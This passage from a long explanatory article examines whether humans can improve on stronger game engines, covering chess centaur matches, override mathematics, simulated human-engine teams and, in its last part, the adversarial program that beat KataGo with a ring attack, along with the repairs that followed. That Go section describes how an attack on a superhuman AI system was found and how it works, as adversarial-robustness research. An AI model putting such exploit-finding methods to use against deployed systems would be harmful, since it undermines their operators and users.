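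If the hardware made Rybka's deficit larger than 240 points, Rybka alone would have scored less, and the grandmasters deserve more credit. How much more depends on how many points a 16-fold hardware difference is worth. Levinson's two remarks about this don't quite agree. He said that 3.5 to 0.5 was exactly the score expected from the two computers alone, which implies a total deficit of about 340 points. He also said that the hardware mattered roughly as much as the difference between the engines, which would make the total 480.

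| Basis for the estimate | Rybka's deficit | Rybka's expected points from six games | Apparent human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine ratings only | 240 | 1.2 | −40 |
| Levinson's expected score | 340 | 0.7 | +60 |
| Hardware as important as the engines | 480 | 0.4 | +200 |

The last column compares Rybka's deficit with the teams' 280 points. Its sign depends on the estimated value of each doubling of speed, which is about 25 points in the middle row and 60 in the bottom row. Nobody had checked this estimate by playing the two computers against each other.

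The forum discussion shows how much this matters. Before Levinson gave the details, Kai Laskos had concluded that Rybka scored no better with a grandmaster than it would have without one, and another member guessed that the grandmaster had made it worse. When the correspondence player Uri Blass learned about the hardware, he objected that Rybka alone probably wouldn't have scored any better. Levinson saw little evidence that Naroditsky had helped or hurt.

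After the second match, Blass proposed that Nakamura with Rybka was stronger than either of them alone but weaker than Stockfish. On this view, Nakamura helped but did not make up for the weaker engine. This fits the results well, but so does the view that he added nothing, and either way the teams remained far behind.

#### The unaided grandmaster

The estimate for an unaided grandmaster is less reliable than the one for Rybka because it comes from subtracting a human rating from an engine rating, and the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Levinson thought the lists understated engines' strength relative to people, so that an engine rated 2500 would probably beat a human rated 2500. If so, a grandmaster alone would have scored less than 0.05 per game, and Rybka's help was worth more than 220 points.

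Robert Maddox, another forum member, suspected the opposite and found it hard to believe that Nakamura would score only five points in 100 games against Stockfish. He suggested settling the question with a long match at normal chess, but expected a grandmaster would need to be paid well to play it.

Stockfish played without an opening book, which also makes the comparison less exact. Engine ratings usually come from games that start from prepared openings, but here Stockfish had to work out its first moves. It also had no endgame tablebase, a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces. These restrictions may have favoured the grandmasters, so they don't help explain why the teams lost.

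### Arno Nickel against Hydra

The best counterexample is about a decade older. In September 2004, Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who later directed the Freestyle Battle, began two games against Hydra, the chess supercomputer that would fail in the first PAL/CSS tournament. He won both and drew a third game, which ended in December 2005. The Chessgames biography *Arno Nickel* gives the result as 2.5 to 0.5.

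Hydra was probably the strongest chess machine in the world. In August 2004 it had beaten Shredder, a leading commercial engine, by 5.5 to 2.5. ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* noted that Hydra's sponsors were interested in matches against a human combined with a program, and Nickel was such an opponent. In June 2005 a later version beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world and playing without an engine, by 5.5 to 0.5. Nickel's own rating in ordinary chess was only about 2100, so he can't have won by being a better unaided player than Adams.

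#### How the two sides played

Nickel had help from engines. In *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives"), he said of his first win that neither human nor machine alone could solve the problems of the position satisfactorily. In his notes on the games, he names none of the engines he consulted, but he includes some analysis by Shredder 8 that members of a computer-chess forum had contributed.

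For the first two games, Hydra ran on 16 processors and examined about 40 million positions per second. The version in the third game used 32 processors and was about five times faster. Each player had 20 days for the game plus two days per move. Nickel said that Hydra had plenty of time and could calculate much deeper than it would in a tournament, but he didn't say how many hours it spent on each move.

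Nickel's opponent therefore had far more computing power than he did. If his engines were about as good as Shredder, Hydra's result against Shredder suggests that they were roughly 140 points weaker than his opponent. That estimate comes from eight games at tournament speed, and the difference may have been smaller when both sides had days to think.

#### How Nickel won

In the first game, Hydra had counterplay on the side of the board where Nickel's king stood. Nickel writes in *Nickel - Hydra* that Hydra then exchanged bishops at a poor moment. After the queens were also exchanged, he had a knight in the centre that Hydra couldn't drive away. Hydra's next moves looked logical but created no threats, and it resigned on 29 March 2005.

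The second game reached a level endgame in which Hydra had a knight and Nickel a bishop. Nickel explains in his notes on the game, *Hydra - Hydra*, that a human with Hydra's pieces would have brought the king to the centre and put the kingside pawns on squares that the bishop couldn't attack. Hydra instead brought its knight to the centre and advanced its queenside pawns. This was still playable but became dangerous later.

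On move 39 Hydra offered a draw. Nickel thought that was a fair result but refused because he felt the audience of an exhibition game would want to see how the two sides handled the rest. On its next move Hydra passed up a clear way to draw, and two moves later it moved its king to the wrong square. A different king move would still have saved the game, but only with very precise play. Hydra ran out of time on 4 May in a lost position.

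If Nickel had accepted the draw, the final score would have been 2–1, so the margin came partly from his willingness to play on. But the result is still hard to explain if he added nothing. A team 140 points weaker than Hydra, drawing half its games, would score at least 2.5 points from three games less than 1% of the time. If his engines had been as strong as Hydra at this pace, with 60% of games drawn, the chance would be about 8%. People also remember this match partly because he won it, which makes both figures weaker evidence than they seem.

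#### The match Nickel lost

In the same period, Nickel played a correspondence match with a much less famous result, against six commercial engines at once, without knowing which was which. In early 2005 he was losing 3.5 to 1.5 with one game unfinished. A reader's list of the results on Chessgames gives him one win, three draws and two losses, which would make the final score 3.5 to 2.5 for the engines.

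These engines ran on good hardware, but they were ordinary programs that Nickel could have bought. If he could reliably add a lot of playing strength to the engines he used, he should have won this match more easily than the one against Hydra.

He offered several explanations in *Das Fernschach lebt*. He had aimed for 4.5 points from six games, so he took unsound risks to win. He also had a full-time job and was playing about 25 other correspondence games. None of the six games reached a complicated endgame, where he thought a human had the best practical chances. His opponents were also partly human-engine teams, because each engine had an operator who concentrated on a single game and could use their own chess knowledge to get more out of the program.

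These are reasonable excuses, especially the last. They also show how easily the human's contribution can disappear when the human is busy, tries too hard to win or faces someone who operates the other engine well. Nickel admitted that the engines were stronger with long thinking times than he had expected.

### Why did Nickel do better than the grandmasters?

The most obvious difference is time. Nickel's first win lasted 43 moves. In a game of that length, the time limits in the Naroditsky match would allow about a minute and a half per move. Nickel had almost two and a half days per move, more than 2,000 times as long. He had time to direct his engines through many lines, while Naroditsky could do this for only a few positions in each game.

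Hydra had the extra time too, so the time must have helped Nickel more than it helped Hydra. That is plausible if, as Nickel believed, Hydra still misjudged quiet positions when it calculated more deeply. A person who notices such a mistake can use the extra days to work out how to exploit it.

Nickel also played Hydra at a faster speed, in the first PAL/CSS tournament, where each side had an hour plus 15 seconds per move. In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), he describes drawing after 102 moves by defending a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break into. The draw is consistent with the idea that he needed slow play to win, but it is only one game.

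The grandmasters also faced a larger gap between engines, so time can't be the whole explanation. Rybka was 240 points behind Stockfish before counting the hardware, while Shredder was perhaps 140 behind Hydra. By the formula, cutting the deficit from 240 to 140 raises a team's expected score from 0.20 to 0.31 without any contribution from the human.

Hydra also had weaknesses that a strong player could recognise. Nickel considered endgames a weak point of most programs at the time, and Hydra lost its second game by mishandling one. Nine years later, Stockfish's endgame play impressed Naroditsky most. A human could once have expected to help in endgames, but by then Stockfish was winning them from positions that looked drawn.

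These differences all occurred together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. To separate them, someone would have to give the same player the same weaker engine and vary only the time per move. Even Nickel's experience suggests that more time would not help indefinitely against the same kind of mistake, because Hydra's chief programmer, Chrilly Donninger, and Christopher Lutz, who prepared its openings, were following his games closely for hints on how to improve the machine.

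## Why is it hard for a weaker partner to improve a stronger one?

A team can choose better moves than its tool only when the human overrides the tool and is right. The human therefore has to find the tool's occasional mistakes among many more good moves, even though the tool evaluates most positions more accurately than the human does. Even noticing a mistake may not be enough, as Naroditsky found when he saw the attack that Rybka had missed.

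### When does an override pay?

Chess engines measure advantages in pawns. Suppose that a correct override gains g pawns compared with the tool's move, a wrong one loses l pawns, and the human is right with probability p. The average result of an override is

pg − (1 − p)l

which is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

When a human overrides a stronger AI, the gain can't be larger than the AI's own mistake, which is usually small. The loss can be much larger, because the human can replace a good move with a terrible one. Suppose a correct override gains 0.05 pawns on average and a wrong one loses 0.30. Overrides must then be right about 86% of the time (0.30/0.35) to break even, so a human who is right in four out of five would make the team weaker.

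The threshold rises as the tool approaches perfect play, because there is less left to gain. If a wrong override still costs 0.30 pawns, the human needs to be right this often:

| Gain from a correct override (pawns) | Break-even chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0 | No override can pay |

The last row applies to endgame tablebases, which play perfectly when few pieces are left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to identify human errors, and notes that even the best players in the world make mistakes in these positions. No player can improve the result against a perfect opponent by overriding a tablebase.

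A better tool also makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the human's suspicions will be false alarms. Suppose the tool makes a mistake on 20 of 1,000 chess moves. The human notices 16 of them, but also wrongly suspects 49 of the 980 good moves, or 5%. If the human overrides all 65 suspected moves, only 25% of the overrides are correct. To reach the 86% threshold, the human could raise no more than two false alarms in those 980 moves. If the tool improves to five mistakes in 1,000 moves and the human's skill stays the same, only about 7% of overrides are correct.

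Overrides that improve the tool's play on average may still leave the team far behind its opponent. Suppose the human makes five overrides in a game, is right 90% of the time, and gains an average of 0.015 pawns per override, or 0.075 in total. If the opponent's moves are better than the tool's by an average of just 0.02 pawns, the opponent gains 1.2 pawns over 60 moves, 16 times as much. Even if all five overrides were correct, they would gain only 0.25 pawns.

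Pawns are a convenient unit, but a team ultimately cares about its expected score. A wrong override lowers that score less when the team is already losing, which gives it some reason to gamble. However, a small improvement also raises the score less when the position is nearly lost.

The average also doesn't show how much more a good move matters at some points in a game than at others. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, let an engine rated 3190 replace a few of White's moves in games between two engines rated 1500. Replacing one move at random left White's score at about 0.51, and replacing up to five raised it only to 0.585. One well-timed replacement raised the score to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. The helper could time its moves well because it was much stronger and could compare its own move with the weaker engine's likely choices. The human partner of a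 strong engine has to recognise the important moments without that advantage.

### Is it enough to override only when confident?

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that overriding the tool only when very sure of a better move can fail, even for people who judge their own reliability perfectly. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by following the more confident partner. They assume that both partners are calibrated, meaning that when one gives a 90% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 90% of the time.

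Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, which is a very low standard. They prove that a reliable rule must follow the same partner every time, except when the other partner is completely certain. Any other rule does worse than both partners in some situations.

Someone who is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often when their partner disagrees. Suppose a player is 90% confident of their move in each of 100 positions and is right in 90 of them. The engine agrees in 88 positions, where the player is always right, and disagrees in the other 12. The player is right in only two of those 12, or 17%. Their 90% confidence is accurate overall but far too high in those 12 positions, the only ones where they could override the engine.

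The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that overriding usually fails. It also deals with single predictions, while a chess game is a long series of connected decisions. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to do better. The weaker partner can limit corrections to obvious errors, where they are certain, or the team can learn from past cases which partner tends to be right when the two disagree.

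### A chess team with a simulated human

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested how much a team can gain by learning from disagreements. A program called Maia took the human's part. It was trained on games between people to predict human moves at a chosen level of skill (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). The version in this experiment was rated 1900, a strong amateur level. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

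Maia and Leela each proposed a move without searching ahead. If they agreed, the team played that move; otherwise, a manager chose between the two. The manager couldn't play a move of its own, so any improvement over the better player came entirely from how it chose.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Their opponent was Stockfish 11, limited to a search depth of one half-move. Each team played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. The Elo figures below come from applying the usual formula to the scores.

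| Who chose the moves | Score per game | Elo difference from the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −106 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | −71 |
| Team with an expert manager, shallow search | 0.4775 | −16 |
| Team with an expert manager, best result | 0.501 | +1 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.5435 | +30 |
| Team with an oracle | 0.799 | +240 |

The trained manager turned a deficit of about 70 points into a lead of about 30 just by choosing well between two players who were both weaker than the opponent. The team scored about 100 points higher than its better member, while choosing at random produced a score between Maia's and Leela's.

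#### Why did the expert do worse than the trained manager?

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish that chose the better of the two proposed moves. Making it search more deeply hardly improved the team's score. At a depth of 15 half-moves, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but the teams with an expert manager never scored more than 0.501. A real team with such an expert would therefore do better to let it play its own moves.

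Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert suffered from a "curse of knowledge". It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a position that was good in theory but that Maia and Leela would play badly.

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. During training, the researchers took positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed and played out the game from each proposed move, with the current version of the manager making the later choices. They trained the next version on the results. The manager was given the position but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which player to choose in each kind of position.

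This fits the results of centaur tournaments, where a player's own chess rating had no detectable effect on winning. But some knowledge of the game still seems necessary. The trained manager's network gave much more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a human who knew nothing about chess would probably produce no synergy.

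A search for simple rules behind the manager's choices found only slight tendencies, such as choosing Maia more often later in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves. A simple model trained to add up features like these chose the same player every time. A deep neural network that combined the features did achieve synergy, with a score of 0.47. So a human would struggle to get the same benefit from a few rules of thumb about when to trust the engine.

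#### What does the oracle's score mean?

The oracle simulated the rest of the game after each proposed move, using the opponent's own program, and chose the move that led to the better result. No real team could do this against an opponent whose replies it can't predict. Shoresh and Loewenstein use the score of 0.799 as a lower bound on what the best possible selection could achieve, and conclude that the potential for synergy is large.

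The oracle's lead probably overstates how much a person could gain from better judgement, because some of it comes from knowing how this particular opponent will reply. Anyone who can see two outcomes in advance and take the better one will score more, even if neither player has any particular strengths. Keren compared intervening with waiting for the next opportunity, and found that taking whichever turned out better raised the score from 0.705 to 0.743.

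### What happens when one partner is much stronger?

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. The expert manager was Stockfish at depth 15.

At the smallest gap between the partners, the trained manager improved on Leela alone. The evidence is modest, since chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. The expert did somewhat better. At the two larger gaps, neither the manager nor the expert achieved any synergy, and only the oracle still improved the team considerably.

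The oracle rarely chose Maia's move in these teams, but it still raised their scores well above Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner can contribute a few very valuable moves. A manager that learns from results gets few examples of these moves among the many positions where Leela's move was better. They may be less rare than the oracle's choices suggest, because its simulations assumed that the stronger partner would play the rest of the game.

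Leela was about as strong as the opponent here, so these teams had no deficit to make up. Even so, at the larger gaps, the two realistic managers couldn't find enough of these rare moves to produce any gain.

The first experiment is more encouraging, because a team overtook an opponent stronger than either of its members. But those members were about equally strong, and the better one was only 71 points behind the opponent. A tool far beyond human ability is much more like Leela, the stronger partner in the unequal teams.

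### What does a simulated human leave out?

Maia doesn't learn during a match or exchange analysis with its partner. It can't have Leela analyse the position after a particular reply, or spend longer on a critical move. Centaurs did these things, and Shoresh and Loewenstein accept that centaurs probably used more sophisticated methods than choosing between two finished proposals. A centaur can also help the engine find a better move by entering part of a line by hand, as testers did with Günes's position, but Maia can't.

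Maia is also only an approximate copy of a human player. It predicts just over half of human moves correctly, which is better than other engines. When it played as part of a team, it kept most of the typical human biases the researchers tested for, such as a preference for captures and checks. But Maia represents an amateur who plays without calculating ahead, so the results may underestimate what a grandmaster could add.

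Newer models have not fully solved this problem. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that Maia-3, a later version, becomes less accurate at elite level. Adding information from Stockfish's search raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in online games by players rated above 3000. This suggests that strong players' moves depend partly on calculation that a model of human intuition lacks.

In other ways, the simulated team had an easier task than a real one. Its trained manager learned from many games between the same partners and the same opponent. Someone facing a new and much stronger AI would have no comparable record.

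People can also sometimes be certain that an engine is wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention collections of unusual chess problems that people can solve by reasoning but that are difficult for superhuman engines. In such a position, a weaker partner can safely override the engine, as the theorem allows. But the position has to arise in the game, and the person has to recognise it.

### Can a tool be built to fit a weaker partner?

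An engine normally chooses its moves as if it will also play the next one. Engineers could instead design it to allow for its partner's weaknesses. Nakamura has described doing something similar with weaker human partners, choosing moves that suited them over the objectively best ones.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in two forms of team chess. In a tag team, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and they can't consult each other. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak partner was a version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100. The opposing team had the same weak partner and an ordinary version of Leela.

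The researchers built three kinds of strong partner. The tree agent adds a search to Maia, so it plans around the moves Maia is likely to play. The expector calculates which choice gives the best average result over the next few moves, given how its partner is likely to play. The attuned agent is a version of Leela with extra training on games played in these teams.

| Strong partner | Tag-team score | Hand-and-brain score | Score alone against Leela |
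|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 0.565 | 0.600 | 0.005 |
| Expector | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.140 |
| Attuned agent | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.125 |

The last column shows how the versions built for tag-team play did in ordinary chess. Leela easily beat all three agents there, but they made better partners than Leela did. The expector, for example, was about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela on its own, yet its tag team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's.

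These results show that a well-designed partner can reduce the harm done by a weak player. They don't show that the weak player made the team stronger than Leela alone, because the opposing Leela also had a weak partner. Some of the advantage came from tricking that weak partner, which would be impossible against an opponent playing alone. A version of the expector that tried only to help its own partner scored 0.57, while one that tried only to trick the opposing partner scored 0.625.

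The agents also had trouble adapting to different partners. Some agents designed for the 1100-rated partner did worse than Leela when paired with a partner modelled on 1900-rated players. They also lost when partnered with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as their usual partner but played in a different style. The expector did better with models of 23 individual players, with a median score of 0.533, although it had no specific model of each player. Hamade and colleagues did not test their agents with real people.

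#### Later tests with human players

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Their assistant recommends the move with the best expected result if the human plays the rest of the game. It estimates this with a model trained on 256 million positions from online games. For a weak player, a slightly inferior move that leads to an easy position may be better than Stockfish's first choice.

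Twenty players took part in 600 games. In each game, the researchers made one move for the player, chosen by either the assistant or Stockfish, and the player then finished the game against a model of someone at a similar level. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the assistant's moves than after Stockfish's, but stronger players showed no difference.

The researchers chose positions where they expected their method to have a large advantage. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, one tailored move raised the win rate for players rated 800 by just over 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's move did. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points.

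Tailored advice also became less useful when the assistant intervened more often. In simulations of full games, it worked better than Stockfish's advice for 800-rated players when the assistant chose up to half of their moves, but for 2400-rated players only when the assistant chose up to about 5%. Beyond those levels, the human played too little of the game for the model of human play to stay accurate.

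Tailored advice is most useful when the human makes most of the moves. A team with a superhuman tool would usually do better to let the tool make them, which limits how much tailored advice can help against a much stronger opponent. Narayanan and colleagues didn't give their players stronger opponents, so the study measures how much advice improves their play but can't show whether better advice would make up for an opponent's greater strength.

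### What do human speed and communication cost?

The break-even calculation so far treats the human's time as free. If checking the tool costs the team c pawns for each override, the human now needs

p > (l + c) / (g + l)

With the earlier figures, an added loss of 0.03 pawns per override raises the threshold from 86% to 94%. At 0.05 pawns, the loss equals the gain, so no override can produce a net gain even if the human is always right. The loss includes the effect of time spent on moves that the human ends up accepting. If someone checks ten moves for every one they override, a loss of 0.003 pawns per check adds up to 0.03 per override.

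Fast games leave little time for checking. The players in the study by Narayanan and colleagues had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, which averages six and a half seconds per move over 40 moves. A human who had to read an engine's analysis in that time could examine very few of its suggestions.

In slower games, the engine may have to stop its own analysis while it tests the human's ideas. Rough estimates from the 2014 grandmaster matches suggest that halving an engine's computing time weakens it by about 25 to 60 Elo points. If testing the human's ideas took up half the engine's time, the loss could cancel out the 31-point lead that centaurs had in the Freestyle Battle. The loss would be smaller if the engine could continue its main analysis on other processors.

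Even a person with plenty of time may find an engine's analysis hard to use. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences engines recommend are often beyond what most players can follow, especially non-experts. A person may understand the first move but not know how to continue the plan. They also can't check a long line of play reliably enough to know when to reject it.

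Hand-and-brain chess shows how much strength a team can lose when its members can communicate very little. Hamade and colleagues estimated that their version of Leela played at about 3050 Elo, and an 1100-rated model scored nothing against it in ordinary chess. But when Leela could only name a type of piece for that model to move, the team scored 0.60 points per game against the model playing alone, a lead of only about 70 Elo points. In one set of games, the weak partner moved the type of piece Leela had named but made a different move from the one Leela had chosen on about 36% of turns.

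People have also played hand-and-brain chess with an AI partner, in an experiment on how they switch between the two roles (*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 2025). A centaur has much better information than players of this format, but still gets no reasons for the engine's moves.

Language models could help by putting the reasons for a program's move into words. But Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a fluent explanation may be wrong, or have little to do with how the program chose the move. None of the 28 groups of language-model studies in their survey tested human-AI synergy. An explanation helps a person decide when to override the program only if it sounds less convincing for bad moves than for good ones, and a language model can produce a plausible argument for both.

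## Can the weaker side win by finding a flaw in the stronger player?

A human partner struggles to spot a strong tool's rare mistakes during a game, but may do better by studying the opponent beforehand. If the stronger player handles some kind of position badly and the weaker side can keep steering the game into it, the difference in general strength matters much less.

### Playing for an engine's weaknesses

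Chess players exploited engines' flaws while engines were still close to human strength. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played eight games against the engine Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won the second and third by playing cautiously and building long-term advantages that the engine's search couldn't detect.

Kramnik was unusually well prepared. He had practised against his own copy of Fritz for several months, and the program's code did not change in the final period before the match. He still only drew, 4–4. He lost the fifth game through a blunder. In the sixth he sacrificed a piece for an attack, which is risky because engines defend such positions very well, and lost again. Kramnik's wins, like Nickel's against Hydra, came when a strong player could still recognise what engines did badly.

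Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo in 2016 is weaker evidence. He lost the next game, so he doesn't seem to have found a method he could repeat. Someone with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least one of five games about 41% of the time.

### How a weak program learned to beat KataGo

The clearest case of a weak player reliably beating a much stronger one also comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine.

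The adversary exploits a mistake KataGo makes about groups of stones that form a ring. It lets KataGo surround some of the adversary's stones with a closed ring, then surrounds that ring from outside. A human can easily see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before it loses the whole ring.

The adversary started with a random network and no information about this weakness. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need to see its network's weights.

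A random player would lose almost every game to the full KataGo and have little to learn from. So the researchers began with an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network, they gradually let KataGo search more.

Their first adversary had exploited a different flaw by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers added a rule to prevent such passes, and this adversary then lost every game. Repeating the training against the protected version produced the ring attack.

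The second adversary used an estimated 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. That is much less than KataGo required, but still a large amount of computing, equivalent to running one V100, a type of data-centre chip, for six years.

The adversary's results against the ordinary version of KataGo depended on how many positions KataGo searched before each move:

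| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human when it searches more than 128 positions. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, but it is slow and doesn't fully protect KataGo. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions in each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

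#### Why doesn't a rating predict this?

The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked as a beginner.

KataGo beats strong humans, humans beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo ranks all players on a single scale. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, but its results against people would put it thousands of points lower.

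*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer of the research, argues that engines with such a flaw shouldn't count as superhuman. This is partly a dispute about what "superhuman" means. Someone who has to beat KataGo needs to know both that it is far better than people at ordinary Go and that it makes mistakes a beginner would avoid.

Greater overall strength didn't protect KataGo from this attack. The adversary did much better against later, stronger networks than against a very early one. When several of the same researchers later trained a new Go engine from scratch, it became more vulnerable to the ring attack as it got stronger.

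### Kellin Pelrine's games

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. According to the Financial Times, which reported his results in February 2023, he was one level below the top amateur ranking. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project and the strongest bot available on KGS at the time.

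Pelrine began by placing a group of stones for the bot to surround. While the bot built its ring, he loosely surrounded the ring from outside and secured enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game. Then he closed off the last escape before the bot's search could detect the danger. The method also worked when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

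Fifteen games are enough to show that he could beat this bot much more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate is 68% to nearly 100%. But the bot did not learn between games, so he could use the same plan each time.

In this human-AI team, the partners did their joint work before the game. This avoids a centaur's main problem, which is having to judge within minutes whether a much better player has made a mistake. Pelrine already knew what the mistake would be, and he could win even if he played worse than KataGo everywhere else.

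The program found the flaw, and a person who understood why the attack worked could adapt it to unfamiliar opponents. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before their program did. Without further training, though, the program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong engines. Pelrine used the same idea to beat Leela Zero even when it searched 100,000 positions per move, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo and the Chinese engine FineArt.

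The adversary is a weaker tool by any ordinary measure, since a beginner can beat it. But the team also had a copy of the opponent to experiment on, and no rating of the adversary would reflect that advantage.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47% of games against the repaired network, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

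In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on the special positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat KataGo again. Finally, they trained a new engine with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from the type Go engines normally use.

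| Target | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
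| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row uses a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which reduces the adversary's share from 14% to 10%. The share in the last row is high because the researchers trained their own engine only briefly. The engine played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

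All these adversaries used forms of the ring attack that seem only slightly different to a person, but KataGo didn't apply what it had learned from one form to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that trains only against itself may rarely encounter these rings, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in almost all other positions.

The repairs did make attacks harder. No adversary in the table came near the original 97% win rate against a repaired version of KataGo. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary with 5% of the target's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096.

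Another attack led KataGo's December 2023 network into positions where it gave away two stones for nothing, apparently overlooking a rule that prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but its win rate fell sharply once KataGo searched more than about 1,000.

Pelrine also beat some of the repaired versions, but less easily. One attack took him more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network when it was searching 512 positions. Another worked on his third attempt, even though the network was searching 4,096.

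The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they can't show how vulnerable KataGo is now. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a program handles badly and doesn't need to train an adversary. A search that needed less computation would help attackers, but it would also help developers, who could train their engines against many more attacks. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully secure.

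### What made the attack possible?

The attack succeeded under conditions that a weaker side can't always count on.

| Condition | How Go met it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed opponent | KataGo's network stayed the same while the adversary trained | An opponent that learns from its losses |
| Many trial games | The adversary played about a million | No copy of the opponent to practise on |
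| Access | The researchers could run KataGo on any position | An opponent that hides its program or its behaviour |
| Free failures | A lost game cost only computing time | A contest that allows one attempt |
| A lasting flaw | The same mistake occurred in several engines and survived repairs | Training that removes the whole class of mistakes |

Wang and colleagues accept that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. Engines trained in other ways, for example against a varied population of opponents, might not have a comparable flaw. In Go, one mistake can also decide the game, because capturing a large ring of stones can reverse a huge deficit. A flaw that hurt the stronger side only slightly would not be enough for the weaker side to win.

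#### An opponent that learns

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing power as retraining it to resist those particular attacks. This favours an opponent that can update itself after a few losses, because the weaker side would win those few games and then have to find a new flaw. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, which would change the engine while someone was searching for its flaws, but they didn't test any.

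They nevertheless conclude that attackers have the advantage overall. The two findings are compatible because the result depends on which side adapts last. Each repaired network in their experiments stopped changing, and attackers could then study it for as long as they liked. Continuing to train the defender is not always enough either. KataGo trained on examples of the ring attack for well over a year without learning to avoid rings in general.

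#### An opponent that hides

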